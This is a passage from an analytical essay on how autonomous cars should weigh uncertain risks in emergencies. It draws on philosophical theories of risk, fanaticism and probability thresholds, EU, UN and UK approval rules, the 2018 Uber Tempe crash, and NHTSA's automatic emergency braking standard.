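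The passenger can also object to being treated as part of an average. Averages suit an insurer because its gains and losses go into the same account, so it can make up a bad year later. A passenger who dies on the cliff road can't make up the loss, and the lives the policy saves are other people's. The policy might still be in everyone's interest beforehand if people took their places in the car and on the road at random, because leaving the road would then cut each person's risk of dying in such an event by a quarter. But places are not random, and someone who drives the mountain road every day and never walks along it would bear the 90% risk in each emergency and gain nothing from the policy.

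### Whom the car acts for

Thoma asks on whose behalf the car is choosing, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The car might act for its user, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who control the behaviour of many cars at once. The single-decision view fits the user, who faces perhaps one emergency in a lifetime, while the fleet view fits the designer, who decides in advance what happens in every emergency of that type.

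Researchers often take the user's point of view without discussing it. In an essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma criticises the Moral Machine, a website where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected answers to crash dilemmas from people around the world. Each question described one car in one crash whose outcomes were certain. Even if the answers were a good guide to what one driver should do, a company that programs thousands of cars faces a different question.

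In Thoma's main driving example, an autonomous car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car with two people in it is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the autonomous car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The autonomous car's passenger is safe either way.

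| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, one choice | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths, 100,000 independent choices | 300 | 200 |
| Thoma's tail probabilities | under 0.1% chance of fewer than 250 deaths | about 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths |

Thoma's first tail probability is slightly too low (the exact figure is about 0.14%), but this doesn't affect the argument. If all 100,000 cars change lanes, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that more people die than if they had all stayed. Thoma concludes that a designer who chose the "safe" option for the whole fleet would be unreasonably averse to risk.

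Thoma thinks many people facing the single choice would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people. This is not obvious, because staying makes it three times as likely that somebody dies. The intuition about the rescue centre is firmer, because the cautious option there guarantees that someone survives.

The economist Paul Samuelson described the underlying puzzle in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of 100 such bets. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had already won or lost, he would refuse the hundredth toss. The ninety-ninth would then be the last, so he would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. Over 100 tosses, the chance of losing money falls to about 0.04%, but the largest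 possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Compared with the certain rescue, the gamble at the rescue centre either saves two more people or one fewer, so it is the same bet with lives instead of money.

People commonly reason as the colleague did, and Thoma agrees that their preferences are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. With autonomous cars, though, different people make the two choices, so there is no inconsistency. A user can prefer caution in one emergency while a designer prefers the lowest expected harm across 100,000 emergencies, but the car can follow only one of these preferences.

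It seems unfair to hold users responsible for a decision that makes sense only across a fleet, especially as they may have to watch the result and live with the memory. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments to let each user choose. Some philosophers favour adjustable ethics settings for these reasons, and Thoma points out that these settings would also have to cover attitudes to risk. On the other hand, designers determine the outcome of all 100,000 choices. To act as each user's proxy, they would have to disregard about 100 additional deaths that they could foresee.

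Sometimes the conflict is only apparent. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Thoma cites, argue that if every user could choose a selfish setting, everyone might end up worse off than under a shared altruistic one, which would give users their own reasons to want a common rule. Thoma says the lane-change case is different because one car's choice doesn't affect the risks another car faces, so a cautious user has no reason to endorse the designer's policy. This seems to overlook that users are also pedestrians and passengers in other people's cars, and they are safer when those cars choose the option with fewer expected deaths.

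Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI agents in general. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, whereas the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude of an "off-the-shelf tool". A robotaxi that a stranger hails for a ten-minute ride looks much more like a tool. But the passenger, who is safe either way in the lane-change case, bears almost all the risk in the cliff-road case. Even people who would let the manufacturer decide about lane changes may think the passenger should have some say in whether the car drives off a cliff.

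### Why risk aversion does not save the passenger

If the single-decision view permits caution, a cautious car might seem less likely to sacrifice its passenger. The philosopher Lara Buchak set out the best-known formal theory of such caution, the risk-weighted theory, in 2013. It keeps the probabilities and values of outcomes but adds a function r for how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

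For an action that causes harm s with probability q and otherwise no harm, the result is

weighted loss = s × (1 − r(1 − q))

The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the weighted loss is expected harm. If r(p) is smaller than p, the agent gives less weight to the chance that things will go well and more to the worst outcome.

People's actual choices give theories like this some support. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a test by the economist Maurice Allais from 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. A theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can accommodate both, because only the first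 pair of options includes one that rules out getting nothing.

The table applies two risk-averse functions to the lane change and the cliff road. The lower weighted loss wins.

| | Expected harm, r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.055 |
| Change lanes | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.063 |
| Stay on the cliff road | 1.2 | 2.36 | 6.9 |
| Leave the cliff road | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

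With r(p) = p², changing lanes is still the better option, because the function roughly doubles the weight of every small chance of harm and so leaves the comparison unchanged. The function in the last column replaces each chance of harm with its square root, so 0.1% counts as 3.2% and 0.3% counts as 5.5%. The roadside person's chance of dying now counts for only 1.7 times as much as that of the two people in the other car, instead of three times, which is not enough to outweigh there being two of them. The car therefore stays in its lane, as Thoma's cautious driver would. A designer who wanted this result would have to choose a steep function, because moderate risk aversion does not produce it.

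On the cliff road, both functions strengthen the case for killing the passenger. Risk aversion gives more weight to the worst outcome, forty deaths, but adds little to the weight of the passenger's death, which is already 90% likely. With r(p) = p², the break-even probability of people being ahead falls from 2.25% to 1.25%. With the square-root function it falls to 0.056%, so the car would drive over the edge if the chance of people being ahead were above about one in 1,800.

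This result differs from the earlier one, in which squaring the probabilities keeps the car on the road, because the two methods square different probabilities. A simple version of Goodall's suggestion squares the chance of death, which shrinks a 3% risk far more than a 90% risk. Buchak's function, in the example above, squares the chance of avoiding death. In Buchak's terms, Goodall's weighting is risk seeking about the total number of deaths, since it accepts a small chance of many deaths to avoid a near-certain single death. The passenger wants the same outcome, but because they object to being the person who almost certainly dies, not because of the spread of possible death tolls.

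Other kinds of caution do no better. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the wish to avoid the worst outcome from ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of acting on uncertain probabilities. If the chance of people ahead might be anything from 0.5% to 5.5%, an ambiguity-averse planner would lean towards the pessimistic end, where staying on the road would mean 2.2 expected deaths. They also mention agents who disregard very unlikely outcomes. Doing so could keep the car on the road, but by leaving the crowd out of the calculation instead of giving it more weight.

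The problem affects one default for designers who don't know how much risk a user would accept, which is to adopt the most risk-averse of the reasonable attitudes. Thoma finds this default attractive because it errs on the side of safety, and Buchak has defended a principle of this kind. It probably works well for a nursing robot deciding whether to call a human nurse, but for the cliff-road car it would select the attitude under which the car most readily drives its passenger over the edge.

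### The same fault in every car

Thoma's result for 100,000 lane changes depends on the choices being independent: if one car misjudges a gap, the next car must be no more or less likely to do so. Human drivers come fairly close to this because they differ in eyesight, experience and attention, but cars that run the same software do not.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw makes changing lanes ten times as dangerous in every car. With the flaw, each lane change has a 1% chance of killing two people, instead of 0.1%. The fleet still kills about 200 people if the flaw is absent, but about 2,000 if it is present. The probability of more than 300 deaths was practically zero when the cars were independent, and is now 1%.

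Adding more cars does not solve the problem of a shared flaw. Variation from independent luck grows only with the square root of the number of choices, so it shrinks as a share of the total, while variation from a shared flaw grows in direct proportion to that number. Over 100,000 lane changes, the standard deviation of the death toll is about 20 if the cars are independent and about 180 if they may share a flaw. Over 10 million, the figures are about 200 and about 18,000. Considering the whole fleet was supposed to make the outcome nearly certain, but to the extent that the cars run identical software, the designer is still making one large bet.

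Expected harm can partly account for this possible flaw. Including it raises the average for changing lanes to 218 deaths (0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 2,000), still fewer than the 300 for staying in lane. Changing lanes loses its advantage only if the chance of the flaw exceeds about 5.6%, and the estimate for staying in lane could also be wrong across the fleet. But the lower average no longer makes a better result virtually certain. A regulator who is especially worried about disasters could now reasonably prefer the option with more expected deaths, even when considering the whole fleet.

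Shared software also lets engineers repair every car at once. If the flaw is present, the first 1,000 lane changes will produce about ten fatal crashes where the designers expected one. A company that monitors its fleet should notice this and withdraw the manoeuvre after about 20 deaths, long before the toll reaches 2,000. Monitoring works here because lane changes are common, but cliff-road emergencies are so rare that the same mistake could persist for years. In the earlier example, unrepresentative training data produced an estimate of 3% when the true probability was one in 32,000. A hundred such alarms would send a hundred cars off the road, killing about 90 passengers and preventing about 0.1 deaths on average. Human drivers also imagine hazards, but they don't all react to the same shadow in the same way.

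### What regulators measure

Approval rules mostly require automated driving to be at least as safe as human driving across the whole fleet, and they leave the company to work out what each car does. Engineers use the term "positive risk balance" for a net reduction in harm compared with human driving.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) amended these rules but left the definition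 unchanged. It made unlimited production possible for vehicles with automated valet parking, while other uses remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the UN Regulation at least. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), issued at the end of July, gives participating countries six months to object, so the UN Regulation is not yet in force in December 2026.

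The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) consider it the clearest of the laws they examined because it openly accepts that some risk will remain, though the government had not yet issued the detailed rules when they wrote. They find German approval law much less consistent. One passage requires automated vehicles to be safer than human-driven ones, another requires them to add no significant danger beyond the normal risk of local traffic, and a third, which would ban every car if read literally, provides for withdrawing a permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out".

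A fleet can have a good average safety record whichever choice its cars make in a rare emergency. If 10,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, they drive 36.5 million hours a year, and the EU's indicative limit would allow them 3.65 deaths. Suppose the fleet has one cliff-road emergency a year. Leaving the road adds 0.9 expected deaths and staying adds 1.2. Either policy can fit under the limit, so a regulator who looks only at the total can't tell whether the company has programmed its cars to sacrifice their passengers.

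The average is also difficult to measure. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving to be 95% confident that its true death rate was below one in 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive that long. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative notes that the UN drafts depend more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

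The guidance for these rules could bring individual decisions back into consideration. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and it allows both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches. If an assessor asked what such a driver would do on the cliff road, the answer would almost certainly not be to drive over the edge because of a 3% chance. A proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE International, could have the opposite effect. It would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Those are the two components of expected harm, so a very rare fault could pass however shocking it was.

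EU law has some rules about individual emergencies. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the software may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of that of people outside. The second rule would prohibit a car from staying on the road simply to give its passenger priority. It does not forbid staying on the grounds that the crowd is probably not there, and it sets no probability at which the car would have to leave the road.

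### Choosing the rule instead of the manoeuvre

On the fleet view, designers could use expected harm to compare rules in advance, then have the car follow the best rule without recalculating in each emergency. One such rule might be never to leave the road deliberately. Philosophers call this general idea rule consequentialism, which judges an act by whether it follows the rules with the best consequences.

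A fixed rule can save lives when the car's estimates are noisy. In the earlier example where the true probability was always 2%, noise alone sent the car over the edge in about 31% of emergencies. Across 1,000 such emergencies, the expected number of deaths is about 831 if the car calculates case by case and 800 if it always stays on the road.

The result changes if the estimates contain real information. Suppose the true probability is 0.5% in 800 of the emergencies and 8% in the other 200, and the car can tell them apart. The average is still 2%, and always staying on the road still causes 800 expected deaths. But a car that stays on the road in the first group and leaves it in the second group causes only 340. To minimize expected harm, a designer would have to add an exception for the second group.

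That exception leads to the standard objection to rule consequentialism. Whenever breaking a rule would reduce expected harm, the designer can improve the rule by adding an exception for such cases. With enough exceptions, the rule amounts to choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm, which is the case-by-case calculation it was supposed to replace.

For real software, the collapse is only partial, because a car has only its own estimates and can't follow the rule "do whatever actually has the lowest expected harm". Exceptions are worth adding only if the software can reliably recognise the cases they cover, since otherwise they add noise. A fairly simple rule may therefore be the best one available, and it is also easier to test. But this defence works only if the estimates are unreliable. If the 3% on the cliff road is accurate and the car can identify such cases, an exception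 for them saves 0.3 lives per emergency, so under the best rule the car drives its passenger off the cliff.

A rule can also have effects that a single manoeuvre doesn't, because people find out about it. Suppose autonomous cars prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the cliff-road exception puts off one buyer in a thousand. The lost sales would then lead to about ten more deaths a year, and the exception would have to apply in more than 33 emergencies a year to save more lives than that. If such emergencies are rarer, the rule with the lowest expected harm keeps the car on the road, even if the car's probability estimates are perfect. De Luca-Baratta's argument for protecting passengers relies on a similar guess about buyers. Critics would welcome the conclusion, but few would accept the reason for it, since passengers would lose this protection as soon as buyers stopped caring about the exception.

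## Ignoring small probabilities

In the cliff-road case, the car kills its passenger to avoid a danger that is absent 97 times out of 100. An obvious safeguard is to make the car ignore any hazard below a certain probability. Philosophers have debated this idea for cases much stranger than any a car would face, and engineers use a version of it to stop cars braking for shadows.

### When harm has no upper limit

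*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, begins with a choice between charities. Charity A is certain to save one person. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or ten on average, so expected-value reasoning recommends it over A. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, which is also ten on average. The probability keeps falling and the number of people keeps rising until Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The average is still ten, so expected-value reasoning recommends Z over A, letting one person die even though Z will almost certainly save no one.

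Philosophers call this fanaticism. Under a fanatical rule, any chance above zero of gaining a benefit, however small the chance, is better than a certain finite benefit if the uncertain one is large enough. Likewise, if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, a tiny chance of a large enough disaster outweighs any certain loss. On the cliff road, the break-even probability qk/N would fall towards zero as the crowd grew, so even a very remote chance would justify killing the occupant if the crowd were large enough.

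Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009, shows how someone could exploit this. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. The mugger raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, is worth more than the wallet. Someone could trick a car in a similar way if it used messages from roadside transmitters. If a message reported 10,000 people on the road ahead, the car would drive off the cliff even with only a 0.01% chance that the message was true.

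Some philosophers nevertheless accept fanaticism, because it follows from principles that are hard to reject. In one of the essay's examples, the devil visits someone who has a year to live and offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise immediate death. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Ten trades give ten billion years with a probability of over 99%. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold either that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse.

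Another argument assumes that uncertainty about distant places shouldn't affect a choice that has no influence on them. Suppose a distant planet will gain one happy life if a coin lands heads. Someone on Earth can choose between a million happy lives if the same coin lands heads, and one happy life if it lands tails and an unlikely event also happens, a combination with a 0.1% chance. The first option is obviously better, and the distant planet should make no difference. Counting that planet, the choice is between a 50% chance of 1,000,001 lives and a 50.1% chance of one. The larger prize therefore makes up for a slightly lower probability, as in each of the devil's trades.

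These arguments are less secure because, as the essay shows, the idea about distant places conflicts with another attractive principle, stochastic dominance, in games with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit and a better chance of reaching some level. At least one of the two must be wrong.

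### Why traffic is different

Designers of cars don't have to settle this dispute, because a car can kill only a limited number of people. If N_max is the largest number of deaths that one collision could cause, leaving the road can never have the lower expected harm unless

p > qk / N_max

Suppose the worst realistic collision pushes a full double-decker coach over the edge and kills 100 people. If the sacrifice gives the car's one occupant a 90% chance of death, the collision must be more than 0.9% likely to justify it. A one-in-a-million chance could never be enough, because the collision would have to kill more than 900,000 people.

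Designers can build this limit into the software by capping the number of victims the planner may assume. The cap would stop the false message about 10,000 people from causing a swerve, and it would also limit the effect of a fault in the severity estimate. But it has to allow for indirect harm, since a car that ends up on a railway line could derail a train. The floor also falls as the risk to the occupant falls. For a swerve with a 1% chance of killing the occupant, it would be only 0.01%, though the occupant would then have much less reason to object.

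The cliff-road case is not an example of fanaticism, because 3% is not a tiny probability and forty is not an enormous number of people. People often act on probabilities as low as 3%. A doctor who thought there was a 3% chance that a headache came from bleeding in the brain would order a scan. But a scan does little harm, whereas leaving the road will probably kill the passenger, and a guard based only on probability does not account for that difference.

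### Treating small probabilities as zero

In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the simplest such guard, known as small-probability discounting. He argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because maximising expected utility can otherwise lead them to gamble away everything they have for almost no chance of a reward. The idea dates back to at least the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000. He chose that threshold because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which men of that age don't worry about.

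The first objection is that a cut-off high enough to protect the passenger on the cliff road is much too high for a residential street. The passenger needs a cut-off above 3%, which is more than 300 times Buffon's figure. But a car with a cut-off of 5% would also ignore a 4% chance that a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. If the estimates are accurate, about 40 children will run out in front of a fleet that passes 1,000 such vans, and the cars won't have slowed down.

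The cut-off also creates an abrupt jump at the threshold. With forty people at risk, a probability of 4.9% would count as no danger, while 5.1% would count as 2.04 expected deaths. A 4.9% chance of killing a hundred people would count for less than a 5.1% chance of killing one. Some arbitrariness is tolerable in a safety rule, as it is in a speed limit, and a designer could smooth the jump. But a smoothed rule would keep the car on the mountain road only if it still gave a 4% risk almost no weight, so the child behind the van would be no safer.

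The second objection is that the decision depends on how finely the software divides the possibilities. Suppose the cut-off is 2% and the software reports a 3% chance of a group on the road. The car counts the risk and drives over the edge. Engineers then improve the software so that it considers hikers, cyclists and stranded coach passengers separately, and it gives each kind of group a probability of 1%. All three fall below the cut-off, so the car now stays on the road, even though the danger hasn't changed. The same thing happens if the software considers 30 possible locations for the group and gives each a probability of 0.1%.

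Petra Kosonen, a philosopher who has criticised discounting, has also examined versions designed to avoid this problem. One of them, tail discounting, ranks an action's possible results from best to worst and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end. If that share is 5%, all the cases in which people are on the cliff road are ignored, however they are labelled, because their combined probability is only 3%.

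But under tail discounting, one danger can change how much another counts. Suppose a car's only risk is a 3% chance of killing a cyclist. The car ignores it. If there is also a separate 3% chance of killing a crowd, that risk takes up three of the five percentage points the car ignores. Only two are left for the cyclist, so the car now counts one point of the risk to the cyclist while still ignoring the risk to the crowd. A designer also still has to choose the share to ignore, so the child behind the van is no better protected.

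### Thresholds that depend on the action

Engineers do better by setting a cut-off for each action instead of each hazard. They commonly use three methods. Software discards detections below a confidence threshold. A persistence filter delays action until a detection has recurred over several frames. A graded response starts with a mild action, such as easing off the accelerator, and reserves severe manoeuvres for stronger evidence. Slowing down also gives the car more time to collect sensor data about what is there.

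The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Let F be the net harm of acting on a false alarm, and M the net harm that the car avoids by acting on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and an expected benefit of pM, so it reduces expected harm when

pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this to one pedestrian who may be in the road, and compares each action with continuing at the same speed. The first two rows use invented but plausible figures for expected deaths. The third row covers the cliff road with one person ahead, where leaving the road replaces a certain death with a 90% chance of one.

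| Action | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down gently | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Drive off the cliff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 9,000. A car that uses them will brake for a 4% chance of a child behind a van, but will need far better evidence before it drives off a cliff to avoid the same child. The formula also avoids the splitting problem, as long as the software applies the threshold to the sum of the probabilities of all the hazards that an action would avert.

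With forty people ahead, however, the formula gives the passenger no extra protection. A false alarm causes 0.9 expected deaths, so F is 0.9. If the people are really there, leaving the road saves all forty but causes 0.9 expected deaths, so M is 39.1. The threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 39.1), or 2.25%, so the car still goes over the edge at a probability of 3%. This threshold equals the earlier break-even probability because the formula solves for the p at which both actions have equal expected harm, so setting a threshold this way amounts to doing the expected-harm reasoning in advance.

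To protect the passenger, a designer has to set the threshold higher and needs a separate reason to do so. Poor calibration is a weak reason, because a designer who corrects the probabilities and also raises the threshold is allowing for the same error twice. A stronger reason is that killing someone needlessly is a worse mistake than failing to rescue someone. A designer who counted a needless sacrifice as ten times as bad would raise F to 9 and the threshold to about 19%. A designer could instead hold that nobody should die on evidence that is more likely to be wrong than right, which sets the threshold at 50% whatever the size of the crowd.

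Both choices lead to more deaths on average. With a 50% threshold, the car stays on the road when there is a 20% chance that forty people are ahead, which means eight expected deaths, against 0.9 for leaving. At a 49% chance, staying means 19.6 expected deaths. People who find the original verdict absurd at 3% may feel differently about these cases, which suggests that their intuition supports a threshold somewhat above 2.25%, but not one as high as 50%. The tenfold weighting fits that pattern better, but its threshold falls as the crowd grows, and is back down to 2.2% with 400 people ahead.

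Persistence filters may seem to be a different kind of guard, because they delay a decision instead of changing it. But a planner that looks more than one step ahead has reason to wait anyway. Suppose that another half-second of data would show for certain whether people are on the cliff road, and that the car could still leave the road afterwards. It would then leave only if they were really there, so waiting would mean 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.027 expected deaths, compared with 0.9 for leaving at once. If there is a probability w that the delay makes it too late to leave the road, waiting costs

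0.03 × [(1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 40]

This is less than 0.9 as long as w is below about 74%, so even a risky delay would be much better than an immediate sacrifice. The calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, because a false alarm can easily last longer than half a second. It also doesn't apply to the original case, in which the car has no time left. But it shows how much worse a planner can do if it treats each moment as its last chance to act.

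### What waiting cost in Tempe

Delaying braking is dangerous when the hazard is real, because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in a second. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling at about that speed in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software was designed to wait one second before emergency braking.

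The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output at each moment. The table summarises the timeline from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
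| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

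The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, when the car was about 350 feet away. But NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions and predicted her path from the new label alone. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Since no label lasted long enough, the software never identified that she was walking across the road. This resembles the philosophers' splitting problem, because the software had divided the evidence that something was crossing among several categories.

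The software also never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Software can ignore a small probability in this way without anyone setting a cut-off, because it has no category for the event. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had reported occasionally meeting people who crossed in the middle of a block. A risk that is negligible on one trip can become substantial over that many.

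When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It didn't warn the operator that this had started. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

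After the delay, a second rule allowed the car to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within set limits on deceleration (7 m/s², or 0.71 g) and on how quickly the braking could build up. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

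The one-second delay probably mattered less than the 4.4 seconds in which the software lost track of the woman's movement. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had braked at once within its limits, it would still have reached her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software allowed the braking to build up only slowly. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These rough figures ignore the extra time she would have had to get clear. The 4.4 seconds, by contrast, were longer than the roughly three seconds a car at that speed needs to stop. In Uber's own simulation, revised software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

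Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. When Volvo simulated that braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. It also shows why the rule against braking merely to soften an impact was a mistake. In the successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so the car didn't have to stop before reaching it.

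The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms, but criticised Uber for combining it with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The operator was supposed to be the safeguard that made the delay acceptable, but she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down.

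Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because the evidence comes from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and Uber had changed much else in the software.

### What braking for nothing costs

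Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but a car that stops without an obvious reason risks this kind of collision.

False braking can do more harm in a truck than in a car. In May 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into false automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a 2026 article in a magazine for truckers, reports that the agency had 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open. Drivers have also told regulators about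 braking set off by the shadow of an overpass, or by a guardrail on a bend. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. The magazine opposes the truck mandate and picks its examples accordingly, but its underlying point about the danger of false braking is sound. If a needless hard stop is ten times as dangerous in a loaded truck as in a car, the threshold for braking in the earlier table rises from 0.2% to about 2%, so the same detector reading could justify braking in a car but not in a truck.

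In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that requires automatic emergency braking in cars and other light vehicles and tests for both missed and needless braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. In track tests, a vehicle must avoid touching another vehicle or a pedestrian dummy. It must also pass two tests in which there is nothing to brake for. In one, it drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. Such plates can confuse some sensors. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles in the lanes on either side.

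In these false-alarm tests, automatic braking may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration to whatever the driver applies, so the standard tolerates a mild response to a false alarm but not a severe one. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because passengers would notice braking of 0.25 g and it could confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that braking below 0.25 g is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

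Several manufacturers and suppliers opposed the false-alarm tests. They argued that two scenarios are weak evidence of how a car behaves on real roads, and that a company could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA conceded that the tests were only a minimum and could not cover every situation, but said that excessive false braking might count as a safety defect. It also considered, but did not adopt, requiring manufacturers to document how they prevent false alarms, or to record data whenever automatic braking cut a vehicle's speed by more than 12 mph. Such data would have been especially useful for estimating F, which can't be estimated well without records of needless braking.

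The sharper dispute was over the requirement to avoid all contact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, proposed letting a car travelling above 30 km/h pass the test if it hit the pedestrian dummy at no more than 25 km/h. The software could then wait for more certainty before braking, which the Alliance said would reduce false alarms. NHTSA refused, saying that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed and that better technology can reduce both collisions and false alarms. Honda had warned that a car on a left-hand bend might brake for a vehicle parked on the right, and NHTSA answered that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not.

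NHTSA is right that better sensors ease the conflict, since changing a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. It is less clear how soon carmakers can supply those sensors. At least one of the six 2023 models the agency tested met all the pedestrian requirements. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for American insurers, found that only 17% of the 2023 pedestrian systems it rated in daylight avoided the dummy in every test, and only 11% of those it rated at night did.

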